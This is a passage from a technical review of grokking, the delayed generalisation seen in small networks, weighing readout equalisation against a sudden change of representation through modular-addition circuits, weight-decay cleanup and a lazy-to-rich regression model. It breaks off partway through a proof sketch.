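# Grokking: gradual equalisation of the readout or sudden change of representation?

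## Delayed generalisation and the two explanations in dispute

In grokking, a small neural network gets nearly all of its training examples right early on, but only much later begins to get examples it has never seen right. Power, Burda and colleagues named the effect in the OpenAI paper *Grokking* (2022). The common practice of stopping a run once the training error is low and test results have stalled can therefore end a run that would have generalised later. Researchers have proposed more explanations since, but *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) still finds no unified one among them. Much of the disagreement concerns what happens inside the network during the delay.

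### The first report

Power and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in missing entries in a table. In the standard example, modular addition, each entry is (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by a prime number p. With p = 113, the table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. The network receives a and b as bare symbols, with no indication that 5 lies between 4 and 6, and has to pick one of 113 answers. The experimenters train the network on a random part of the table and test it on the rest. A network that has only memorised its training answers will do no better than chance on the test entries, or about 1%.

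In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of this table. Test accuracy came close to 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

The most dramatic curves in the original paper come from a related task, division mod 97, with half the table used for training. Training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely moved for the first 100,000 and took close to a million to catch up. For this run, Power and colleagues switched off weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero, to show how late generalisation can start. The switch from addition to division makes little difference, because every non-zero number mod 97 is a power of one fixed number. Dividing therefore amounts to subtracting exponents mod 96, and the two tasks are indistinguishable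 to a network that receives only symbols.

The delay appears only when data are scarce. With larger training sets, Power and colleagues saw the two accuracy curves rise more or less together. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports the same for addition mod 97, where the delay appears with 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs in the training set and disappears with larger fractions.

Onset is the point in the late rise at which test accuracy first passes 5% of its eventual maximum, and offset is the point at which it passes 95%. For sparse parity, the onset threshold is 60% because guessing already scores 50% on this yes-or-no task.

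### Encoder, readout and probe

Almost any network that sorts inputs into classes has the form

f(x) = W φ(x).

The encoder, φ, is all the layers before the last linear one. It turns an input x into a list of numbers, φ(x), called the representation. The readout, a matrix W, turns that list into one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) trained networks on modular addition. In one of these networks, φ(x) has 256 entries and W has 113 rows, one for each possible answer.

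When a network fits its training pairs but fails on the others, test accuracy alone does not show whether the fault lies in the encoder or the readout W. The encoder might scatter the unseen pairs so badly that no W could classify them correctly, or it might place them sensibly while W relies on directions that happen to work only for the training pairs.

The usual tool for telling the two explanations apart is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). One freezes the encoder, sets W aside, fits a new linear classifier to the representations of the training pairs, and tests it on the test pairs. If the new classifier does much better than W, the representation was good enough and the errors came from W. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the probe learns from the same training pairs as W and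 can pick up the same bias. Chou and colleagues fit theirs with strong weight decay, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### The kernel, lazy training and rich training

The dispute also leans on a way of describing training through similarities between inputs. Take a network with a single output, and let g(x) be the list of derivatives of that output with respect to every parameter. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, as the inner product of two such lists:

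K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′) + h(x) · h(x′),

where h(x) keeps only the derivatives for the encoder's parameters. The kernel measures how far training on one input spills over to another. A gradient step on x′ moves the parameters along g(x′), which shifts the output at x in proportion to K(x, x′). In a real network K drifts as the parameters change. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinitely wide layers it stays constant.

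Training is lazy when K hardly changes from start to finish. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) defines the term by comparing the network with its linear approximation around the initial parameters. Training counts as lazy if the two start from the same point and stay close until the end. The approximation can still be nonlinear in the input, but it is linear in the parameters, so it predicts by kernel similarity to the training examples, with the similarities fixed at the outset. Training can become lazy when the network is very wide, or when its output is multiplied by a large factor α, the output scale, and the learning rate is reduced to match. With a large α, the outputs reach their targets after parameter changes of order 1/α, which are too small to alter g much, provided the initial output is near zero.

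In rich training, g and K change to suit the task. For example, the pairs (3, 5) and (110, 11) both add up to 8 mod 113. A lazy network keeps whatever similarity its random initial weights give these pairs, whereas a rich one can learn to treat them alike. Chizat and colleagues found that image-recognition networks performed worse when pushed into the lazy regime, so the success of such networks in practice probably depends on rich training.

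In lazy training, the encoder still helps to fit the data. The first term in the formula for K comes from the readout and the second from the encoder. Jacot and colleagues point out that the second term remains even at infinite width, because each hidden unit barely changes but the many small changes add up. Lazy training therefore differs from training the readout alone, although Chou and colleagues come close to equating the two when they attribute most of the learning in that regime to the readout.

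### What is in dispute

The first view derives from *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023), which proposed that a network first fits its training data with its initial features and learns useful features late. On a strict reading, the representation changes little until onset and then reorganises. Chou and colleagues argue against this reading, which is stricter than what Kumar and colleagues wrote. The 2023 paper describes late feature learning without saying that it switches on at a particular moment, and it reports that grokking fades continuously as the output scale is reduced. Rubin and colleagues' theory of two-layer networks is closer to the sudden picture. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* summarises that theory as saying that the distribution of hidden weights changes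 abruptly.

The second view, called readout equalisation here, is that of Chou and colleagues. They argue that the representation improves throughout training, but more slowly than the readout learns to fit the training data. Early updates to W therefore favour the training examples, and this bias fades as the encoder improves. They write that grokking reflects "a gradual equalization of readout direction as representation quality catches up".

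The second view makes two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first, that the representation improves gradually, was not new in 2026. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) already treats it as known that, in modular addition, circular arrangements of the numbers form gradually after the network has memorised its training set. The claim about the readout is newer and more contestable. A slowly improving encoder could explain the delay by itself, even if W were about as good as any readout could be at each moment.

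The table lists what the strong form of each view predicts. Chou and colleagues state the contrast in the first row explicitly. The other rows are inferences from the two views.

| Observation | Representation reorganises at onset | Representation improves throughout, readout starts biased |
|---|---|---|
| Representation quality before onset | Stays near its initial level, then changes sharply | Improves from early on, with a sizeable share of the total gain before onset |
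| Fresh probe fitted before onset | Does about as badly on test pairs as the network itself | Beats the network on test pairs, increasingly so as onset nears |
| Training with the readout frozen from the start | Delay remains, since the encoder causes it | Delay shrinks or disappears, since W cannot acquire a bias |
| Training with the encoder frozen | No late rise, whenever the freeze begins before onset | No late rise if frozen at the start; a partial rise if frozen shortly before onset |

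The first row tests only the claim about the encoder. An early rise in quality would be evidence against the strict form of the first view, but we could not conclude anything about W from it.

The probe tests the readout more directly. If representation quality rises steadily but a fresh probe keeps failing until onset, the early progress was real but not yet usable, at least by a classifier trained on those pairs, and the evidence that W caused the delay would be weak. Chou and colleagues add that probe accuracy and test accuracy coincide in the lazy regime. This can be only roughly true, because a probe on φ(x) has access to only the first term of the kernel, while a lazily trained network uses both terms.

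Kumar and colleagues still saw grokking in a small regression network with all readout weights fixed at 1, so a bias in W cannot be necessary for every case of grokking. But a defender of the second view can reply that when W is fixed, the encoder can adapt the training examples' representations to it, so that the bias appears one layer earlier instead of in the readout.

Freezing the encoder can separate the two views only if it is done at the right time. If the encoder is frozen at its random initial values, neither view predicts a late rise in test accuracy. (If the initial features happened to suit the task, test accuracy would be good early and there would be no delay to explain.) Freezing the encoder shortly before onset is more informative, because any further rise in test accuracy must then come from W. How much of the encoder is frozen also matters. *Towards Empirical Interpretation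 of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports grokking on modular arithmetic with random embeddings that never train, but the layers above them were free to learn.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "sudden". It can mean fast in training steps, but even the original example of grokking may not be sudden in that sense. In the division run, test accuracy began to rise at around 100,000 steps and was close to perfect near a million, so the rise took up most of the run. It looks abrupt on the logarithmic time axis usually used for these plots.

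Accuracy also exaggerates speed because it counts an answer as right only when the correct class has the highest score, so a smooth improvement can look like a jump. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of a network whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test input while its accuracy stays at zero, because one wrong answer remains slightly more probable. A steep accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that the representation changed quickly. Chou and colleagues disagree with the strict lazy-to-rich reading about how fast, in this first sense, the representation changes.

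A change can also be sharp across finished runs that differ in a control parameter, something the experimenter sets before training, such as the amount of data. Power and colleagues found that, for a task of composing permutations, when around 25–30% of the data was used for training, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Compounded over five points, that makes the wait five to eight times as long, a steep but smooth increase. Other controls also act smoothly. In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), enlarging the initial weights gradually shifts a network on modular addition from steady learning to grokking.

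The third meaning comes from physics, where a phase transition is a change that becomes truly abrupt as the system grows without limit. No single network can show this, because the change is always smooth in a finite system. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to loose use of the term because a steep curve at one size is not evidence of a transition; one has to check whether the curve keeps getting steeper as size increases. They took p as the size in modular addition and found that a measure of the representation changes more sharply with the training fraction as p grows. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that such work usually relies on isolated quantities without deriving how they should scale.

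Even a true transition of this kind would not settle whether networks change gradually or suddenly during training. Bi and colleagues compared networks across training fractions, measuring each at the end of training. Two runs on either side of the boundary could end in very different states even if the one that generalises got there in small steps.

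## Modular addition: what forms inside the network before test accuracy rises

To tell whether a network reaches its final state gradually or suddenly, researchers have to track its internals through a single training run. They have done this most thoroughly for addition, where they can work out what a good internal representation looks like. In an early attempt, *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) explained the delay by how fast two parts of the network learn relative to each other.

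### Fast decoder, slow embeddings

Their toy model learns ordinary addition, without the remainder. Each number i gets a trainable vector Eᵢ, its embedding. The model adds the embeddings of the two inputs and passes the sum to a small network, the decoder:

output(i, j) = Dec(Eᵢ + Eⱼ).

Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9. The decoder will get 5 + 9 right if E₅ + E₉ equals E₆ + E₈, because it receives the same input for both sums. The four embeddings then form a parallelogram. Liu and colleagues measured the quality of a representation by the fraction of possible parallelograms that it contains. Random embeddings score about 0, and embeddings evenly spaced along a line score 1. The accuracy they calculated from the embeddings' structure agreed well with the accuracy of the trained networks.

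Training creates parallelograms because the decoder has to give the same output for any two training pairs with the same sum. If the decoder never maps different inputs to the same output, the embedding sums have to coincide. Liu and colleagues turned this into what physicists call an effective theory, a simpler model that leaves out most of the moving parts. They dropped the decoder and assumed that the embeddings, rescaled to a standard size, follow the gradient of

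ℓ = (average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|²) / Σ|Eₖ|²,

where the average runs over training pairs (i, j) and (m, n) with equal sums. This problem is linear, so the initial arrangement splits into independent components, each of which decays exponentially at its own rate. Two components never decay, since they only shift or stretch the whole arrangement. The slowest of the others has a rate λ₃, and with learning rate η it shrinks by a factor of e about every 1/(λ₃η) steps. In the example that Liu and colleagues plotted, the embeddings needed roughly three times that long to settle on a line.

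With too few training pairs, λ₃ is zero and the data do not force the numbers onto a line. For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts that λ₃ becomes positive at about 40% of the table, and trained networks showed a threshold in the same place. Above this threshold, λ₃ grows with the amount of data, which would explain why larger training sets shorten the wait before test accuracy rises.

Nothing jumps in this theory. But because it omits the decoder, it also can't say why training accuracy reaches its maximum so much earlier than test accuracy. For that, Liu and colleagues gave the embeddings and the decoder separate learning rates, varied both between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², and noted when training and test accuracy reached 90%. A fast decoder with slow embeddings memorised the training set and never generalised. When the embeddings learned somewhat faster than the decoder, the network generalised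 without a delay, an outcome the paper calls comprehension. Grokking occupied a band between the two. (In further sweeps over weight decay, some networks failed even to fit the training data.)

This is an early version of the "two speeds" idea that Chou and colleagues proposed in 2026, although the two papers divide the network in different places. Liu and colleagues' decoder includes hidden layers, which are part of the encoder if we write the network as Wφ(x). A fast decoder could therefore overfit in those hidden layers without the readout W overfitting. The phase diagram supports a race between early and late layers, but not specifically one between the encoder and the readout.

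Liu and colleagues also trained a transformer on addition mod 53, but the results bear less clearly on the dispute. After 1,000 iterations, it got every training pair and about 10% of the test pairs right, and a projection of the embeddings onto their two main axes showed no pattern. After 20,000, it got every pair right, and the same projection showed a circle. It looks like the representation changes when the network generalises. But a two-dimensional projection is crude, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no such method is guaranteed to find structure that exists. When they projected the initial embeddings onto the main axes of the finished network, some of the final structure was already visible.

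### The algorithm in the finished network

A more sensitive instrument became available once Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had worked out how a trained network does the sum. Theirs was the one-layer transformer for p = 113, trained with strong weight decay. It places the numbers on a circle, with a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and going past 113 brings one back to the start, as the task requires. The computation has three steps:

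1. The embedding layer turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle layers multiply and combine these to get the cosine and sine of the sum: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output layers compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

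The last step is linear in cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), the quantities from the step before. A good encoder therefore has to supply both, and a good readout only has to weight them by cos(wc) and sin(wc).

With a single frequency k, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14, for example, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two cosines rules it out. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed adds up five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, used different sets of three or four frequencies.

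Strong evidence supports this reading of the network. The five cosines account for 95% of the variance in the class scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else from the class scores lowered the loss by 70%. The part outside the five frequencies was mostly noise left over from earlier in training.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

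A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the final circuit uses, so they could look for it at earlier points in training. They defined two progress measures based on these key frequencies. For the restricted loss, they kept only the key frequencies in the network's class scores, which shows how well the circuit does without interference. For the excluded loss, they removed only the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs, which shows how well the network can still answer from memory.

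| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

During the 8,000 epochs in the middle row, the training and test losses barely changed but the excluded loss kept rising, so the network was relying increasingly on the circuit to get the training pairs right. A version of the network restricted to the key frequencies generalised before the full network did. The full network got unseen pairs right only in the cleanup phase, once the remaining memorised components had shrunk enough. Memorisation ended at around 1,400 epochs in all five runs, but the timing of the later phases varied.

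These results support a third reading of grokking, besides a sudden change of representation and readout equalisation. The generalising circuit forms gradually, and test accuracy jumps when weight decay removes the memorised components that had been masking the circuit. Like readout equalisation, this implies that the network contains a good solution before its outputs reflect it. However, the memorised components can be in any layer and are removed by weight decay, whereas on Chou and colleagues' account the obstacle is the bias in W, which fades as the encoder improves.

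Nanda and colleagues' measurements suggest that cleanup does reach beyond the readout. They tracked how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, both in the embedding layer and in the map from hidden units to class scores. In both places concentration rose slowly at first and then steeply during cleanup. The restricted loss also bends where the test loss starts to drop. Someone who believes in a sudden change of representation can fairly point to this: the circuit appears gradually, but part of the encoder does change quickly around the jump. (Whether the classifier or the embeddings become organised first is a separate question, which later experiments took up.)

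Using the final frequencies to judge an earlier network is also a problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes this as typical of progress measures, which researchers derive from the completed mechanism and then apply to earlier checkpoints. The choice of five frequencies depends on information from the whole run, and a classifier fitted at epoch 5,000 using only the training pairs might not have found them. The restricted loss therefore shows that a useful signal was present, but not that any readout could have learned to use it at the time.

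*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) has the same problem in a stronger form. It reports that plain ReLU networks (ReLU is a common rule for hidden units) learn input weights shaped like square waves, whose phases already fit together as addition requires. Heavy label noise stops these networks from generalising but leaves most of the phase structure in place. Idealised networks built from the extracted phases reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the originals. The same procedure gave substantial accuracy when training accuracy had just reached its maximum and the real network could not yet generalise at all. The paper concludes that grokking "sharpens" an algorithm already present. But a good part of this sharpening comes from the reconstruction, which itself supplies the clean waveforms.

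Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, ran a test that avoids the problem. They trained a network with one hidden layer on addition mod 31, in 20 runs, and chose updates 4,500 to 12,000 as their window before starting. Within that window, every run kept perfect training accuracy and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. The share of hidden activity that depends only on a + b rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. Even the theoretically best solution for a closely related network reaches only 0.4, so this rise is larger than it looks.

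At intervals during training, they also fitted what amounts to a linear probe on the hidden layer, using only the training pairs. The probe reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own readout, W, did. In between, the encoder was already good enough and W limited accuracy. Readout equalisation predicts this gap, which the restricted loss could not show.

It is less certain how far this applies to ordinary training, because Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used an unusual optimiser and started from a large first layer. Apart from weight decay, their optimiser moves the weights a fixed distance at every update, so the readout may take longer to catch up than it would under a standard optimiser. They also proved that a refitted readout can be accurate from the first update while the network becomes accurate only at the end, but the proof assumes specially constructed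 starting weights. The readout may also lag for some reason other than early updates biasing it towards the training examples.

Later theory has kept the outline of Nanda and colleagues' account but changed some of the details. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed two-layer networks with 512 hidden units and p = 23. Each hidden unit ends up with a single frequency. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that the frequency that starts out largest and best aligned between the input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the others. This may be why Liu and colleagues could see traces of the final structure in untrained embeddings. The network as a whole uses all 11 available frequencies, and the errors of individual units cancel as in a majority vote. The transformer, by contrast, settled on five of 56 frequencies. He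 and colleagues also find three stages, but they count both of the later ones as generalisation, with weight decay pruning noise and refining the features. Their account therefore draws a less sharp line between building the structure, before test accuracy rises, and the cleanup that accompanies the rise.

### Why weight decay removes the memorised answers

The memorised components fit the training data, so the cleanup explanation needs a reason for training to discard them. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed one based on weight decay in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. The training loss keeps falling as the scores of the correct answers grow, but larger scores normally require larger weights, and weight decay shrinks the weights. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from a small parameter norm, the overall size of its weights. When two circuits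 both get the training data right, shifting weight from the less efficient one to the more efficient one lowers the total loss.

Memorising takes more of the network's capacity with every training pair, because the network has to store each one. A general rule takes the same capacity however many pairs there are, so above some critical amount of data it takes less than memorising.

Grokking also requires the generalising circuit to be learned more slowly than the memorising one. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation that replaced the two circuits with fixed lookup tables and trained only their strengths. The test loss fell late, as in grokking, when the generalising table was learned more slowly but needed smaller weights than the memorising table to produce the same output. The delay vanished when both tables were learned at the same speed, and the test loss never fell when the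 generalising table needed larger weights.

The account also led to predictions that nobody had tested, and these are the best reason to take it seriously. If a network that has already grokked continues training on a small enough part of the data, memorising becomes more efficient than generalising again, and the network should stop generalising. Varma and colleagues found this "ungrokking" in one-layer transformers with p = 113. Final test accuracy dropped sharply once the reduced training set fell below a certain size, which was nearly the same whatever the strength of the weight decay. This was also a prediction of the account, since the strength of the weight decay doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient.

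They looked for networks that generalise late but only partly, using training sets near the critical size. They trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, or 12–16% of the table, and at least six behaved this way. One levelled off at 83% test accuracy. The theory allows such cases but does not strictly require them.

Varma and colleagues leave open why the generalising circuit develops slowly. Their theory assumes that it develops more slowly than the memorising circuit, so it doesn't establish whether the slow part is the encoder, or whether that part improves steadily. The theory explains only why the network doesn't stay with the memorised solution once it has both.

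The explanation based on parameter norm also depends on weight decay, which grokking doesn't always need. Kumar and colleagues, who proposed the lazy-to-rich account, trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay. The network still grokked, and its weight norm grew during training. They used squared error, which gives the class scores fixed targets, so the norm wasn't growing to make the scores ever larger. It is hard to see how a saving in parameter norm could have driven generalisation in that run.

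Varma and colleagues acknowledged that earlier reports of grokking without weight decay made their explanation incomplete. They suggested that gradient descent has a built-in bias similar to that of weight decay, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of the two effects. This fits the observation, repeated in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), that without weight decay the transition tends to come much later and be less sharp. The same paper suggests that regression tasks probably cannot grok without weight decay, which conflicts with Kumar and colleagues' regression experiments. The conflict probably arises because a network that has fitted its targets exactly has no gradient left to follow, whereas Kumar and colleagues' networks had fitted theirs only approximately.

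Circuit efficiency is therefore a good explanation for transformers trained with weight decay, and an unlikely one for grokking in general.

Even where weight decay is essential, it seems to help the circuit form as well as clean up. When Nanda and colleagues switched it off, their transformer did not grok and the excluded loss never rose, so the circuit apparently never formed. Dropout, which randomly disables hidden units during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) likewise treats weight decay as a threshold for Fourier structure to form in two-layer networks.

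*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) links this to the move from lazy to rich training. In its experiments, structure suited to the task kept emerging in the neural tangent kernel after training accuracy reached its maximum. Across a grid of 84 × 90 settings, the time to generalise varied inversely with the product of learning rate and weight decay. If weight decay both builds the circuit and removes the memorised answers, switching it off cannot show which of the two causes the jump in test accuracy.

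### Compression after the jump

If the cleanup account is right, the network should keep removing leftover structure after test accuracy is already high. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, measured how long this continues using the effective rank of the embedding matrix, which is roughly the number of directions over which the embeddings spread. The effective rank is exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), where qᵢ is the i-th squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values.

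Truong trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, plain feed-forward networks) on arithmetic mod 59 for 200,000 steps. When test accuracy first reached 90%, the effective rank was three to five times its final value. In the networks that grokked fastest, it was about 50 at the transition, out of a possible 59, and fell to about 7. The fall took another 17,000 to 18,000 steps, about as long as the network had needed to grok. The figure depends on how close to the final value counts as finished, but it was at least 10,000 steps in every variant. In a one-layer transformer, the effective rank at 90% accuracy was 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value. Truong uses these results to correct a 2024 paper by Yunis and colleagues, which reported that low-rank solutions appear at the same time as the drop in test loss.

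Liu and colleagues had seen something similar in 2022, when the effective dimension of their transformer's embeddings rose until generalisation and then fell steeply. But the timing of the compression varies with the architecture. By the time test accuracy reached 90%, Truong's MLP had completed 66% of its total compression and a basic transformer 87%. With layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer, the same transformer had completed only 25%. These percentages come from few runs, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

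Timing also depends on what one measures. Truong cites a 2026 paper by Sivasankar in which a measure of the Fourier circuit's synchronisation reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before the jump. A single reading of any such quantity near the transition can mislead, and this includes measures of class separability such as critical dimension.

Continued compression fits poorly with the view that the representation reorganises at onset. A single reorganisation should be largely over once the network generalises, but most of the compression in the transformer with layer normalisation happened afterwards. The finding doesn't rule out a steep change at onset, because the 90% mark lies near the end of the rise in test accuracy. The compression completed by then could have happened during the long delay or during the rise itself.

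Readout equalisation fits more easily with an encoder that keeps changing, but this gives it little direct support. The readout can't have depended on changes that came after test accuracy was nearly perfect. Low rank also isn't the same as a good representation. One group of Truong's MLPs levelled off near 99% test accuracy with little compression, as its effective rank was 46 at the transition and 42 at the end. Another group, trained with a slightly larger weight norm, had a similar effective rank of 48 at the transition but ended at 12.

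Cleanup best explains the continued compression, but not in its simple form, where weight decay just shrinks the weights. Truong held the total weight norm constant in the main experiments, so the networks could compress only by redistributing weight. In other MLPs, trained with weak weight decay and no fixed norm, the effective rank stayed at about 22 for a while after grokking, then collapsed to about 4 as the total norm roughly doubled.

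## Polynomial regression with a fixed readout: the lazy-to-rich account

The main example behind the lazy-to-rich account uses no weight decay and keeps the readout fixed. Kumar and colleagues chose a network simple enough that they could write its test error as a formula and track each part of the error through the delay.

### The network and its task

Each input x is a list of D random numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1/D. The network has to learn the function

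y(x) = ½(β · x)²,

where β is a fixed direction. The network's output is

f(x) = (α/N) Σ (hᵢ + (ε/2)hᵢ²), with hᵢ = wᵢ · x,

where N is the number of hidden units and wᵢ is the weight vector of the i-th unit. The N terms in the sum are the representation. The readout adds them up with every weight fixed at 1, and α is the output scale. Kumar and colleagues trained only the weight vectors, using plain gradient descent on squared error.

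The constant ε sets how strongly each hidden unit curves. The target is purely quadratic, so hidden units with a small ε, which are nearly linear, suit it badly. This makes ε a measure of how well the initial features fit the task. In a wide network the random weight vectors average out to zero at the start, and the neural tangent kernel is

K(x, x′) = x · x′ + ε²(x · x′)².

Lazy training learns each eigenfunction of this kernel separately, at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. Linear functions of x have eigenvalue 1/D. For quadratic functions, the paper's main text gives 2ε/D², but its appendix derives 2ε²/D², which matches the kernel above. (The squared length of x is also quadratic and has a larger eigenvalue, but it carries no information about β.) With D = 100 and ε = 0.05, the appendix value means that lazy training learns linear functions 20,000 times faster than the quadratic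 functions it needs.

The kernel also determines how much data the network needs. A fixed kernel gives the same eigenvalue to roughly D²/2 quadratic functions, so learning which combination of them is the target takes on the order of D² examples. A network that can turn its weight vectors towards β has to learn only the D components of β, which takes on the order of D examples. Grokking should therefore occur when the number of training examples P is well above D and well below D². In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the network never generalised with 50 examples and grokked with 120, while with 500 the training and test losses fell together.

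### Three sources of test error

The output depends on the weight vectors through only two averages. One is the mean weight vector w̄. The other is the matrix M, the mean of wᵢwᵢᵀ, which records the directions over which the weight vectors spread. In terms of these, the expected test loss is exactly

¼(|β|²/D − αε Tr M/D)² + |αεM − ββᵀ|²/(2D²) + α²|w̄|²/D.

The first term, which Kumar and colleagues call the variance error, is large when the overall size of the weights is wrong. The second, the misalignment error, is large when the weight vectors don't line up with β. The third, the power in linear modes, penalises any linear part in the output, because the target has none.

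In a run that grokked, the linear part grew first. The network was fitting its training examples with a linear function, which its initial kernel learns fastest. This didn't help on unseen inputs, because the target has the same value at x and −x, so no linear function correlates with it. The test loss rose while the training loss fell. After about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the weight vectors began to align with β, the linear part shrank, and the test loss fell.

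This sequence fits the lazy-to-rich account well, but it doesn't show whether the features changed abruptly. A follow-up paper, *Asymptotic Dynamics for Delayed Feature Learning in a Toy Model* (2024), derived equations for the same model in the limit of large D, with P/D held fixed. The equations matched simulations with two hidden units and D = 3,500. The gap between test and training loss closes as P/D grows, and at P/D = 15 it opens as α increases from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹.

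For small α and plentiful data, the equations can be solved for early training. The alignment of a hidden unit with β grows from a small value A₀ as exp(3εt/2), starting at the first step. The losses start to drop only at about t = (2/3ε) ln(1/(αA₀)), when the alignment is large enough to affect the output. So in this model a late drop in loss does not require a late start to feature learning. However, training and test loss drop together in this regime, so it isn't grokking. When ε is small, which favours grokking, the paper predicts that the alignment will get worse before it gets better. The representation would then neither stay fixed until onset nor improve throughout.

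### Lengthening and removing the delay

If the delay comes from slow feature learning, anything that slows feature learning should lengthen it. Kumar and colleagues tested this mainly by varying α. They subtracted the network's initial output and divided the learning rate by α² so that the output started to move at the same speed in every run. On the regression task, raising α lengthened the delay continuously, and a small enough α removed it. With very large α, the network hardly learned features and its final test loss was high.

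Lowering ε also lengthened the delay but improved the final test loss. Kumar and colleagues explain this by saying that a network with bad initial features is forced to learn good ones.

In a further experiment, Kumar and colleagues kept α fixed and varied the labels. They used random inputs and took as targets the eigenvectors of the initial kernel, ranked by eigenvalue. The network generalised at once on the first eigenvector, grokked on the 70th and never generalised on the 100th. Since the data have no algebraic structure to learn, this is good evidence that a mismatch between the initial kernel and the task can produce grokking.

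Kumar and colleagues then varied α in networks that other researchers had found to grok. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, those researchers had produced the delay by making the initial weights very large. Reducing α shortened the delay continuously until it disappeared at α = 0.0001, even though the initial weights were still as large. Kumar and colleagues concluded that large initial weights matter because they make training lazy. In the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, the delay was gone at α = 0.15.

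They report the same trend in a network that learns to imitate another network, but this result adds little. They measure accuracy in that experiment as the share of answers within 0.001 of the target. Their appendix shows that the training and test losses fall together throughout, and that the apparent delay depends on this threshold.

### What the fixed readout shows

In the regression network, the bias towards the training examples is in w̄, an average of first-layer weights. The encoder first overfits and then corrects itself, and the network groks although the readout is never trained.

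So a defender of readout equalisation would be right to reply that the bias has moved one layer down. But in saying so, they give up the view's distinctive claim that the representation develops before the readout. That leaves a fast way of fitting the training data and a slower way that generalises, which Kumar and colleagues would accept. Fitting a fresh readout early in the run would probably not have helped either, because while the weight vectors still point in random directions, the hidden units favour no quadratic function over another, and P is far too small to determine the right one.

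When Kumar and colleagues also trained the readout, the linear part still rose first and the alignment came later, so fixing the readout did not create the effect. But they did not measure how much the trainable readout added to the delay, so a biased readout may still cause much of the delay in the classifiers that Chou and colleagues studied.

### A proof that the change can be abrupt

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for when the transition should happen, which Kumar and colleagues did not provide. Its theorem is the strongest formal argument that grokking is abrupt.

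It applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, written cᴸ. Plain ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, although the proof also requires smoothness, which ReLU lacks. Lyu and colleagues also use the symbol α, but for a large factor that multiplies the initial weights. The weight decay λ is small and shrinks as a power of 1/α. The initial output is zero, and the network learns a two-class task by gradient descent in continuous time. The argument goes as follows:

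1. Because the network is homogeneous, large weights act like a large output scale. The network can fit its training data while the direction of its weights hardly changes, so training is lazy.
2. Weight decay then shrinks the weights. Their size at time t is about αe^(−λt), and their direction still hardly changes.
3. At time (log α)/λ their size is down to about 1 and the amplification is gone. To keep fitting the training data, the network has to change the direction of its weights, and lazy training ends.

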